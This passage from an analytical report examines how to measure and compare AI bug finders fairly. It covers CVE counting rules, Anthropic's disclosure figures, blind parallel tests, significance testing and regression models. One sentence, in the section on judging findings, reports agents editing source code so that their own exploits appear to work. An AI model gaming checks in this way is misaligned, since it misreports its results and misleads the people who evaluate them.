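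Projects also have very different rules for what gets a CVE. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (jericho, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel team issues them on the principle that any bug could be a security bug, and that it published the third-highest number in 2025. The kernel developer gregkh lists 2,308 CVEs for Linux and 843 for Microsoft in the first half of that year, and complains that other vendors submit only the ones they feel like. A finder that searches the Linux kernel will therefore get more CVEs for the same number of bugs than one that searches a project with stricter rules.

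### Reported and fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software and a ledger of individual findings. As of November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed). Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, most of them without an outside review, and maintainers had patched 629. The models' yield is therefore about 60 times larger if one counts candidates rather than patched findings.

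Its growth also depends on the stage. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the numbers of reported and patched flaws from the dashboard's launch in May:

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |

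Patches grew fastest, more than sixfold in five months, largely because maintainers needed time to work through the early reports. Growth in patches is therefore a poor measure of how much Anthropic's finders improved.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reaches a very different conclusion from the same programme. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, notes that ledger entries marked "fixed" rose only from 202 in September to 217 in November. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patched findings rose from 421 to 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 of them are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The claim that fixes have nearly stopped therefore depends on which count is used.

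CVE totals also vary by source. VulnCheck searched CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel, and credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. Anthropic's dashboard lists 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories. Adding those two figures doesn't give the number of bugs, because one finding can have both a CVE and an advisory, and at least four findings on the list have two CVEs each.

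### Merging, severity and delay

Merging duplicates can make a total fall while the search continues. The ledger had two entries marked as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. This conflicts with VulnCheck's view that duplicates rose because other people found and fixed the bugs while Anthropic's findings waited. Merging the duplicates and dropping some withdrawn entries reduced the number of reported findings between October and November.

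*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 entries remained after duplicates and withdrawn findings were excluded. Counting the duplicates as separate bugs would have made the total 1.3 times as large. Counting rules had a smaller effect in PROBE, where 4,296 bug-fixing changes contained 4,763 separate bugs before any filtering, so counting bugs instead of fixes raised the total by 11%.

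Who rates severity matters even more. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Switching from the maintainers' ratings to Claude's would multiply the count of serious vulnerabilities by 1.8. That factor may not apply to other findings, because maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue an advisory.

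Counting flaws by publication date adds a delay that has nothing to do with skill. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says the usual practice is to disclose a vulnerability 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans to cut the period to 30 days for high and critical flaws from January 2027. Suppose a finder discovers 100 such flaws a month and each one waits the full period. Flaws found in November and January would all be published in February, and those found in December and February would be published in March. The published count would double for those two months even though the rate of discovery had not changed.

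Maintainers' limited capacity can hold a count down for longer. According to a passage from Anthropic's update that skybrian quotes, some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Help Net Security notes that published CVEs often dip because people went on holiday or fell ill. A monthly chart of reports to curl would also show a sharp drop in July, when curl's maintainers were resting.

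### What to report instead of a CVE count

The most useful thing an evaluator can report is how many bugs the old finder reports when it searches the same version of the target with the same budget, and the same people confirm the results under the same rules. Three of the four ratios are then 1, and only skill is left. When nobody can run that test, readers need enough information to estimate each ratio themselves:

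| Ratio | What to report |
|---|---|
| Pool | The exact version searched, its audit history, and when each bug entered the code |
| Skill | The model and harness separately, including any changes to the harness |
| Budget | Spending, the number of runs including failures, and hours of human work |
| Counting | Candidates, distinct bugs and confirmed bugs, with who confirmed them and who rated their severity |

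Pesoli and colleagues propose a similar list of sixteen items, including maintainers' review time and the engineering work on the harness. Their list omits the target's version and audit history, which readers need to estimate the pool ratio. Evaluators should also report when each bug was found and when it was published, so that a shorter disclosure period isn't mistaken for a faster search.

Failed runs belong in the budget because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed. The run that found Anthropic's best-known OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but all the runs together cost up to $20,000. They produced "several dozen" findings, which Pesoli and colleagues take to mean 24 to 48. If the total was $20,000, the average cost was $417 to $833 per finding. Human checking can cost as much again. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that reviewing the 112 reports from the first Firefox scan would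 take $5,600 to $56,000 of experts' time.

If the old budget is unknown, the evaluator should give a range for the skill ratio and state the assumptions behind it. In the invented case, "1.8 to 7, if the extra budget multiplied the yield by 1.5 to 6" is much more informative than "12 times as many bugs".

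## How should finders be compared on code whose bugs are unknown?

An evaluator can compare finders without a list of known bugs by running them on the same version of a target and checking everything they report. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, prefer tests on unknown bugs because AI models may have seen the answers to older benchmarks in training. They cite an analysis in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples than on others.

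### A parallel test

The evaluator starts by freezing one version of the target and giving every finder an identical copy. The evaluator should also record the target's audit history, since uplift depends on it. Korda and Evron chose their eight test projects for popularity, variety and exposure to outside input, but audit history was not one of their criteria.

Every finder then searches its frozen copy of the code before developers fix anything in that version and before anybody publishes a finding. Otherwise later finders would have fewer bugs left to find, or could read about the bugs online. Urgent repairs need not wait, because the evaluator can privately report serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers, who can fix the live code while the finders search the frozen copies offline.

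An evaluator can match finders' budgets by number of runs, which favours the model that costs more per run, or by spending, which favours the cheaper one. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws by reading source code. XBOW still thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses, because it costs much less. Equal spending is the more useful comparison for someone buying a tool. An evaluator who can afford it could make both comparisons by running each finder at several budgets.

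Each finder also needs several runs, because a single run can be very misleading. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, the open model Gemma 4 31B missed a known flaw in the FreeBSD operating system the first time it scanned the relevant file, but reported it in all seventeen later runs.

Some runs fail without anyone noticing. Cloudflare warns that an error from the model's provider can arrive as ordinary text, so the harness records a broken search as a completed one that found nothing. Cloudflare's harness marks empty searches as "shallow" and runs them again. A comparison has to apply the same rerun rule to every finder and count the reruns towards the budget.

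The evaluator then puts all the findings in one list, removes the finders' names, rewrites the reports in a common format and merges duplicates. Judges decide which findings are real without knowing which finder reported them. If there are too many findings to check, the judges can take a random sample with the same share of each finder's reports. They should test each claim on a clean copy of the code, because Cloudflare has seen agents edit the source to make their own exploits work.

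Judges shouldn't see the finder's severity ratings. Carlini and colleagues report that hired experts gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers agreed much less often in Garrity's later comparison. The two comparisons covered different findings, which could explain the gap, but the experts may also have been influenced by Claude's ratings if they saw them first.

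### Relative recall

In a parallel test, B's uplift over A is B's yield divided by A's, because both finders search the same pool of bugs and its unknown size cancels out. The shared pool also means that neither finder has easier bugs to look for.

An evaluator who wants a score for each finder can use relative recall, the share of all bugs confirmed by any of the compared finders that one finder reports. On the pool of 100 easy and 100 hard bugs from earlier, A finds 85 on average and B finds 100, with 65 in common. That makes 120 distinct bugs, so A's relative recall is 85/120, or 71%. Adding finder D, which is good at the hard bugs and poor at the easy ones, raises the number of distinct bugs to 181:

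| Finder | Yield | True recall | Relative recall, A and B only | Relative recall with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 42.5% | 71% | 47% |
| B | 100 | 50% | 83% | 55% |
| D | 85 | 42.5% | n/a | 47% |

A's score falls from 71% to 47% although its findings haven't changed. Bugs that every finder misses don't count, so relative recall is never lower than true recall and can be much higher. The overestimate is largest when the finders are alike. If the third finder had been a second copy of A, the total would have risen only to 127 and A's relative recall would still have been 67%.

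B's uplift over A is 1.18 in every version of this test because both scores have the same denominator. Uplift is therefore the safer figure to compare across tests of the same target. Relative recall means little without a list of the finders that took part.

### How many bugs a comparison needs

Suppose that in one test, 14 bugs turn up only in B's reports and 5 only in A's. The ratio is 2.8, but by the usual standard of 0.05, this test doesn't show that B is better. If the two finders were equally good, each of these 19 bugs would be as likely to come from A alone as from B alone, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 14 heads in 19 tosses is 3.2%. Doubling that, because A could equally have come out ahead, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.064.

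This is the exact McNemar test. It excludes bugs that both finders reported, since those don't favour either one, but shared bugs do affect the uplift. If A and B also had 10 bugs in common, B's yield would be 24 and A's 15, an uplift of only 1.6.

| Found by B alone | Found by A alone | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 28 | 10 | 0.005 |

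With counts of 14 and 5, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from just under 1 to about 10. If B's true advantage on such bugs were 2.8 to 1, a test with 19 of them would reach significance about 41% of the time. An 80% chance of reaching significance would require about 35 bugs, or about 200 if the true ratio were 1.5 to 1.

Many hardened targets can't supply that many bugs. The hardened target from the start of this report has 10. If a finder detects half of them and a fuzzer independently detects a fifth, then on average the finder would report four that the fuzzer misses, and the fuzzer would report one that the finder misses. The table shows that even five to nil isn't enough to conclude that one is better. AISLE compared itself with Anthropic's Mythos Preview by counting FreeBSD security advisories in a chosen month. One of Anthropic's three came out shortly before that month,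 so the score was three all or three to two in AISLE's favour, depending on whether that advisory counted. Neither score is evidence that one finder is better.

Hardened code can give a clearer result than neglected code if it still contains plenty of bugs. In the original pool of 200, B would find about 35 bugs that A misses, and A would find about 20 that B misses, for a p-value of about 0.06. After two searches by A, 94 bugs remain, nearly all of them hard. Of these, B would find about 18 that A misses, and A would find about 4 that B misses, for a p-value of 0.004. Evaluators can also get more bugs by using several hardened targets, but they then have to allow for differences between the targets.

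The test treats each bug as a separate discovery. If B found one mistake and then six copies of it elsewhere, 7 of its 14 bugs would amount to one discovery. Counting them once leaves 8 against 5, with a p-value of 0.58. The judges can also miss that A and B reported the same bug, which credits each finder with an extra bug found alone. Three such errors would turn 14 against 5 into 17 against 8 and raise the p-value to 0.11.

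### When the searches happen one after another

A new finder often arrives after developers have fixed the bugs the old one found. If A searches the pool of 200 bugs first, it finds 85, and B then finds 35 of the remaining 115. Comparing those yields would make A look more than twice as good as B.

The easiest remedy is to rerun A alongside B on the current version. A would find about 21 bugs and B 35, an uplift of 1.7. That ratio is correct for the current code, but not for the original code. For curl, this would have meant taking one of the earlier AI tools that Stenberg lists and rerunning it on the version that Mythos Preview searched in May. The result would have shown whether that tool also had few bugs left that it could find.

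If there are two similar targets, A can go first on one and B on the other. Here are the average yields if each target has the same 200 bugs:

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | A finds 85 | B finds 35 |
| Target 2 | B finds 100 | A finds 20 |

The first searches give the correct uplift, 100/85, but only if the targets match. In the second searches, B finds 35 bugs that A missed, and A finds 20 that B missed. A parallel test would also credit 35 bugs to B alone and 20 to A alone. Adding the first and second searches together gives B 135 bugs and A 105, a ratio of 1.29. That is closer to the true ratio than the result from either target alone, but still too high, because going second reduces A's count by a larger proportion than B's.

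If finder A has already searched the code, the evaluator can give finder B the version from before that search, so that B faces the same bugs that A faced. The evaluator should also run A again, because few old runs have good records of their budget. B may remember the published fixes unless its training data ends before they came out. Mozilla could still run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the Firefox version that Opus 4.6 first searched, which would answer many of the questions the original scans left open.

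### The choice of baseline

An earlier model in the same harness is the best baseline for measuring progress in AI, because holding the prompts and tools constant shows what the new model adds. The harness should suit both models, though. If developers adjusted it for months using the new model's output, the earlier model may do worse than it would in a harness that suited it.

A fuzzer is a better baseline for a maintainer who already uses one and wants to know what an AI finder would add. On code that has been fuzzed for years, the fuzzer may well find nothing, and then the uplift ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. The evaluator can still give a lower bound. If an AI finder reports eight bugs and the fuzzer none, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio starts at about 1.7 and has no upper bound.

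Human experts are the most expensive baseline and the hardest to match on budget, because an evaluator could equalise either money or working time. Most experts now use AI too, so the evaluator has to state which tools they had. Companies sometimes compare AI with experts without running a test. For example, Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks. Unless experts search the same code, nobody can check whether they would have found the same flaws or how long they would have taken.

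### Anthropic's comparisons on OSS-Fuzz projects

The comparison that Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026 meets several of these standards. They ran Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, with one run per model on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a fuzzer can feed input into the code). They graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

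Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. It had 2.2 to 2.4 times as many crashes at tiers 1 and 2 as each earlier model if their tier 1 and tier 2 counts are separate, or 3.4 to 4 times as many if the tier 1 count includes the tier 2 crashes.

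Luck can't explain Mythos Preview's lead, which is at least 320 crashes even at the lower ratio. If the models were equally good and never crashed the same entry point, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 29 crashes. Crashes in the same project may be correlated, but even if they always came in groups of seven, about the number of entry points per project, the standard deviation would be only about 78.

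The judging was also fairly blind, because a crash counted the same whichever model caused it. But the test misses bugs that don't crash the program. The results also count entry points, and one bug may crash several, so 595 crashes could come from far fewer distinct bugs.

The models had the same number of runs, but the runs did not cost the same, which could greatly affect the comparison. AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort has assumed that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token (a small chunk of text) as Opus 4.6. If each run used a similar number of tokens, Opus 4.6 could have had five runs for the price of one Mythos Preview run. In PROBE, five runs of a model found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct bugs or findings as one. A similar gain would give Opus 4.6 between about 250 and 600 crashes, so the gap at the lowest tiers might nearly vanish, though extra runs would be much less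 likely to match Mythos Preview's ten tier 5 results. This estimate is very rough, but it shows why the April figures don't establish how much better Mythos Preview is at finding bugs on a fixed budget.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in June, selects its targets differently. It keeps about 830 entry points, in 228 projects, for which somebody already had an input that crashed them. The models get no clues about the flaws.

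| Model | Any memory-safety crash | Crash that lets an attacker write to memory, or worse | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 32.4% | 13 targets |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 31.1% | 12 targets |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 18.2% | None |

Mythos Preview crashed about 9% of entry points in April and 77% here, presumably mostly because the newer set leaves out entry points with no known crash. Its uplift is also much smaller here, at 1.25 over Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is newer than the April baselines, but the test also limits the uplift, since even a perfect finder would reach only 1.6 over a baseline that scores 61.5%.

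If earlier Claude models found the original crashing inputs, the set favours finders that detect the same sort of bugs as those models. It also leaves out entry points where only a better finder would succeed.

Mythos 5 crashed about 27 more entry points than Mythos Preview. If the two models succeeded independently, about 280 entry points would have crashed for only one of them, and the p-value would be about 0.1. If they mostly crashed the same entry points and differed on only about 100, the p-value would be about 0.01. Readers could calculate the actual p-value if Anthropic published how many entry points each model crashed that the other did not.

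Epoch AI thinks this benchmark may be the closest thing to an unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities, though it also measures exploitation. The ranking can depend on which of the two skills is compared. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at spotting flaws in this evaluation but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as substantially better than Opus 5 on OSS-Fuzz. A higher overall score could come entirely from better exploits, so readers interested in bug finding need the any-crash figures.

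### AISLE's test of small models

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. He gave eight models the function containing each of two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, found the FreeBSD flaw. Only one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another got most of it.

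The small models were given only one function to examine, which spared them much of the search that Mythos Preview had to do among thousands of functions. The prompts also contained hints. The OpenBSD prompt, quoted in the LessWrong essay, named the operations involved in the flaw and the condition under which they go wrong.

The test also had no safe code at first, so a model that called almost everything vulnerable would have done well. After a reader raised the problem, Fort ran six of the models three times each on the FreeBSD function with the flaw fixed. Three reported a vulnerability every time, and only one correctly reported none in all three runs. The small models did describe the original FreeBSD flaw correctly, so they weren't just guessing that the code was vulnerable, but in a real search they would also have raised false alarms on the other functions.

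Fort acknowledges most of this. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and argues that a good harness narrows the search anyway. OpenAnt, Korda and Evron's system, does this automatically. It reduced the encryption library OpenSSL from 15,232 functions to 390 that outside input can reach, then to 49 that seemed exposed to attack. But OpenAnt selects functions without information about where the bugs are, so it can discard a vulnerable one, and it still leaves 49 to check. Fort's selection avoided both problems because he already knew where the bugs were.

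Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the selection helps. The company ran five larger models eight times each, first on the whole file containing each flaw and then on the function alone, with a simple prompt to find the vulnerability. This table shows how often four of them named the right FreeBSD function as the main problem and explained part of how the flaw works:

| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
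|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, never succeeded on the whole file and did poorly on the function alone. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Even with the function alone, Opus 4.6 and Qwen each explained it fully in only one of eight runs.

Semgrep concludes that the models can't find these flaws without extremely revealing hints. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reaches the opposite conclusion, using GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a workflow that reviews code in chunks. All three companies sell security products or services, and Semgrep's advice to first use conventional analysis to pick out suspicious code fits what it sells.

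Semgrep's result also doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better, because Semgrep didn't run it. Anthropic's researchers found the OpenBSD flaw across a thousand runs, and they haven't published how often Mythos Preview finds it when given the right file. A model that misses the flaw in all eight runs could still have up to about a 30% chance of finding it in any one run.

Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, dealt with some of the objections. He built a simple scanner and used it to test six models on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. They reported the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly flagged the fixed version in 1 of 18. The scanner should detect the flaw just as often when scanning the whole codebase, because it checks every file separately.

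Scanning more code does produce more false alarms. When clearbluejar ran the same scanner with Gemma on about 50 FreeBSD files, it approved 30 findings, one of which was a real defect. An extra check for whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 to 5. Fort's own scan of about 35,000 files, using a different model, left hundreds of findings. He reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked and reported several real bugs, at least one of which a maintainer has confirmed. All of his scans and tests cost under $100 in total. These results are much better evidence than the original test that cheap models can find new bugs, but they don't show how those models compare with Mythos Preview.

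In the comments on the LessWrong essay, Fort accused its author of confusing these "toy experiments" with AISLE's full product, and pointed to vulnerabilities the product had found in curl after Mythos Preview's scan. The author replied that the original study was still flawed, and that the follow-up had rediscovered only the easier of the two bugs. Both points are fair. AISLE's curl results may show that its product is good, but not what a small model would do on its own.

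All of these replications also share a bias that better prompts wouldn't remove, because they test other models on flaws that Mythos Preview is already known to have found. In the pool of 200 bugs, A would find 65 of the 100 that B finds. If an evaluator tested A only on B's discoveries, A would score 65% and B 100%, which would put B's uplift at 1.5. If the evaluator tested B only on A's 85 discoveries, B would score 76% and A 100%, and A would seem to be the better finder. Fort also made the second kind of comparison, when he checked whether other small models could detect a 26-year-old FreeBSD bug that his scanner had found. Every model he tested detected it in at least two of three runs, but he did not test Mythos Preview.

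## How can results from targets with different histories be combined?

Few evaluators can afford to run every finder on every target. A statistical model can still combine results from finders that each searched only some of the targets, if those sets of targets overlap enough.

### A regression for finders and targets

The simplest model adds up three effects on a logarithmic scale:

log(expected yield) = finder effect + target effect + β × log(budget)

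Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, so expected yield in this model is the product of a finder factor, a target factor, and the budget raised to the power β. The target effect covers both the number of bugs and how hard they are to find, and the model does not separate them. Evaluators usually fit the model by Poisson regression, which treats each yield as a random count around its expected value and can therefore include searches that find nothing.

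Take two new finders, again called A and B, that always have the same budget:

| | Neglected target | Middling target | Hardened target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | not run | 52 |
| B | not run | 24 | 5 | 29 |

A found 52 bugs in total and B found 29, but on the only target that both searched, B found twice as many as A. The regression therefore estimates B's uplift over A as a factor of 2. It predicts that B would have found 80 bugs in the neglected target and that A would have found two or three in the hardened one.

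The uplift estimate depends only on the 12 and the 24, because the model can fit A's 40 bugs and B's 5 exactly by adjusting the effects of those two targets. If the 12 and the 24 are independent counts, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from 1 to 4. The paired test on a single target can be more precise, because it also uses which bugs both finders found.

The regression can estimate only ratios between finders. If both finder effects rise by the same amount and every target effect falls by that amount, all the predicted yields stay the same. The data therefore can't show whether B found 80% or 8% of the bugs in the middling target.

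### What happens without a shared target

Without the middling target, the data consist of A's 40 bugs in one target and B's 5 in another. Any uplift fits them perfectly:

| Assumed uplift of B over A | B's predicted yield in the neglected target | A's predicted yield in the hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 5 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.5 |

Running A again on the neglected target and B again on the hardened one would not help, however many times the evaluator did it.

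Software may still give an answer, because many fitting programs apply a small penalty to large effects, which makes them choose one solution when several fit equally well. With these two yields, such a penalty would split the eightfold gap evenly between finders and targets. The program would then report that A is about 2.8 times as good as B, a figure that comes entirely from the penalty.

Two finders tested on different targets can also be compared through a third finder that was run on both. Suppose a fuzzer found 48 bugs in the neglected target and 3 in the hardened one. A found 0.83 times as many bugs as the fuzzer in the neglected target, and B found 1.67 times as many in the hardened one, so B's uplift over A is again 2. But this estimate combines the errors of four counts, two of them very small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 9.

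The link also assumes that the fuzzer is equally good on both targets, relative to the other bug finders. If the second target is hardened because it has been fuzzed for years, the fuzzer will do unusually badly there, and B will look better than it is.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar statistical model to compare AI models that were tested on different benchmarks. An AI model's expected score rises from 0% to 100% along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To make sure the benchmarks were linked, they left out models with scores on three or fewer of them. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Epoch AI used a modified version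 of this method for the cybersecurity index that put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend.

Hardly any published bug-finding results are linked in this way. Epoch AI thinks curl may be one of the hardest vulnerability-finding tasks anyone is known to have given Mythos Preview. To estimate how hard it was, someone would have to run other finders on the version of curl that Mythos Preview searched in May. AISLE's August search doesn't provide that link, because developers had changed the code and fixed many bugs by then.

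### Estimating the effect of budget

To estimate β, the evaluator has to run at least one finder at two or more budgets. Otherwise, a finder that always has a larger budget will look more skilled. In PROBE, the benchmark of bugs that maintainers later fixed, runs at different reasoning efforts imply a β of about 0.42 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With these values, doubling the budget multiplies the yield by about 1.3. If B had used four times A's budget on the middling target, the larger budget alone would have multiplied its yield by about 1.8, and its uplift would shrink from 2 to 1.1.

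A single β is only an approximation, though, because β varies with both the budget and the target. For Luna, it falls from 0.57 between the two cheapest settings to 0.33 between the two most expensive. In the earlier example, where each doubling of the budget adds two bugs, β is 0.07 on the neglected code and 0.79 on the hardened code. Budgets therefore need to match most closely on hardened targets.

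### How much PROBE's repositories differ

PROBE gives a good idea of how much the choice of target can affect results, because many finders searched the same 20 projects. Paina and colleagues report that mean recall ranged from about 3% on sqlglot, a tool for parsing database queries, to over 40% on the template engine liquidjs and the data-checking library jsonschema. The jsonschema figure is unreliable because the reference set has only six bugs from that project, compared with 32 from liquidjs.

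The finders largely agreed on which projects were hard. Ranking the projects by each finder's recall gave a Kendall's W of 0.75, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between the rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

Comparing finders on different projects could therefore be very misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high effort, found 53% of the reference bugs in liquidjs and 8% of those in sqlglot, while GPT-5.6 Luna, at medium effort, found 33% and 1%. Comparing only Luna's result on liquidjs with Sol's on sqlglot would make Luna look four times as good.

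Recall already accounts for the number of reference bugs, so these differences come from how hard the bugs were for AI finders to detect. If two equally good finders each searched one randomly chosen PROBE project, their recalls would differ by a factor of two or more roughly half the time.

Simple measures of the projects don't explain much of this variation. Paina and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.27 between a project's number of reference bugs and its mean recall. Calculating the same correlation from their data gives −0.25 for code size and almost zero for commits per thousand lines. With 20 projects, none of these correlations is statistically significant. Recall was higher in TypeScript (25%) than in Python (11%) or JavaScript (12%), but it varied widely among the six TypeScript projects. Audit history might explain some of the remaining variation, but PROBE has no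 data on it.

These results mostly support the regression's basic assumption. Sol's recall at high effort was between 2 and 4 times Luna's at medium effort on fifteen of the projects, so a single ratio works fairly well for most of them. The ratio was only 1.6 on liquidjs and about 7.5 on sqlglot. Part of the difference comes from a ceiling on recall, since even a perfect finder could have only three times Luna's recall on liquidjs. These ratios are not true uplifts, because Sol cost far more to run.

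### Estimating the difficulty of each bug

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams, deals with this ceiling by modelling each bug separately. In its simplest form,

log(odds that a finder reports a bug) = finder's ability − bug's difficulty

where the odds are the chance of reporting the bug divided by the chance of missing it. The model estimates every finder's ability and every bug's difficulty together.

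Estimating bug difficulty and finder skill together matters because a bug's failure rate depends on which finders have looked for it. A bug that three of four weak finders miss has the same failure rate as one that three of four strong finders miss, but the second is probably harder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses item response theory for this reason, running models up to 32 times on each question. Bugs in hardened code raise the same problem if only the best finders search that code.

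Suppose a target has 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones, and the stronger of two finders has three times the weaker one's odds of reporting any bug. Their average results might be:

| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker finder | 50 | 10 |
| Stronger finder | 75 | 25 |
| Found by neither | 12.5 | 67.5 |

The stronger finder's uplift is 1.5 on the easy bugs and 2.5 on the hard ones, although the gap in ability between the finders is the same for both. Uplift can therefore rise as code is audited more heavily, even if neither finder specialises in hard bugs.

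Data from a real codebase leave out the bugs that nobody found, whereas exam results include the questions that nobody answered. Here, 80 of the 200 bugs are missing, and 84% of those are hard. If an evaluator treated the other 120 as the whole pool, the stronger finder's recall would appear to be 83% instead of 50%. Its advantage in odds would also look too large, at 4.5 to 1 on the easy bugs and 7.5 to 1 on the hard ones.

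The evaluator can avoid the second error by counting only bugs that exactly one finder reported. On average, the stronger finder reports 60 bugs that the weaker one misses, and the weaker one reports 20 that the stronger one misses, which gives the correct ratio of 3. Leaving out bugs that neither finder reported doesn't affect these counts. But the method works only if the gap in ability is the same for every bug, and it can't show how many bugs both finders missed.

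*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair vulnerabilities planted in real projects, without being told what or where they are. Because the vulnerabilities were planted, the ones each agent missed are known. All eleven agents failed the same 20 tasks in four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the 250, or 79%. If the 20 unsolved tasks had been undiscovered bugs in ordinary code, they would have been missing from the total, and Claude's score would have appeared to be 198 out of 230, or 86%.

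Even when evaluators know about an unsolved task, they can't tell exactly how hard it is, only that it was too hard for the finders that tried it. Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason, because few AI models have done well on them yet.

Item response models also need a lot of data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used answers from up to 192 models to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Few codebases have been through even ten comparable searches. Each bug also belongs to only one target, so finders that share no target still can't be compared.

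### Estimates from counts alone

Ecologists have tried to use repeated counts of unmarked animals to estimate both the size of a population and the chance of detecting each animal. If this worked for bugs, an evaluator could estimate the number of bugs without deciding which reports describe the same one.

The information comes from how much the counts vary. Suppose a finder searches the same target many times and reports 10 bugs on average:

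| Pool | Detection probability | Average yield | Standard deviation of yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 3.1 |

The finder's yield varies more from run to run when it detects few of the bugs than when it detects half of them. But as pools get larger, the difference in variation between them soon becomes too small to measure in practice. An evaluator would need roughly two dozen runs to tell a pool of 20 bugs from a pool of 100, and more than 800 to tell 100 from 1,000.

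*N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts* (Royle, 2004) made better use of such data by combining counts from many sites. An N-mixture model assumes that the number of animals at each site follows a common distribution, such as a Poisson distribution, and that observers detect each animal with the same probability on every visit. The model weights every possible population at each site by its probability. It can also account for conditions that affect the population, such as habitat, or detection, such as weather.

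Royle simulated surveys with 20 sites, five visits and about 40 animals in total. The typical error was 5 animals when observers had a 50% chance of detecting each one, and 30 when the chance was 25%. Many AI finders have recall well below 25%.

Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, solve a similar problem in factory inspections, where two inspectors count defects but nobody knows which ones both found. With one inspector, nobody can separate the number of defects from the chance of detecting them. With two, items that have more defects tend to give both inspectors higher counts, and this shared variation makes separate estimates possible:

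average number of defects ≈ (first inspector's average × second inspector's average) / covariance of their counts

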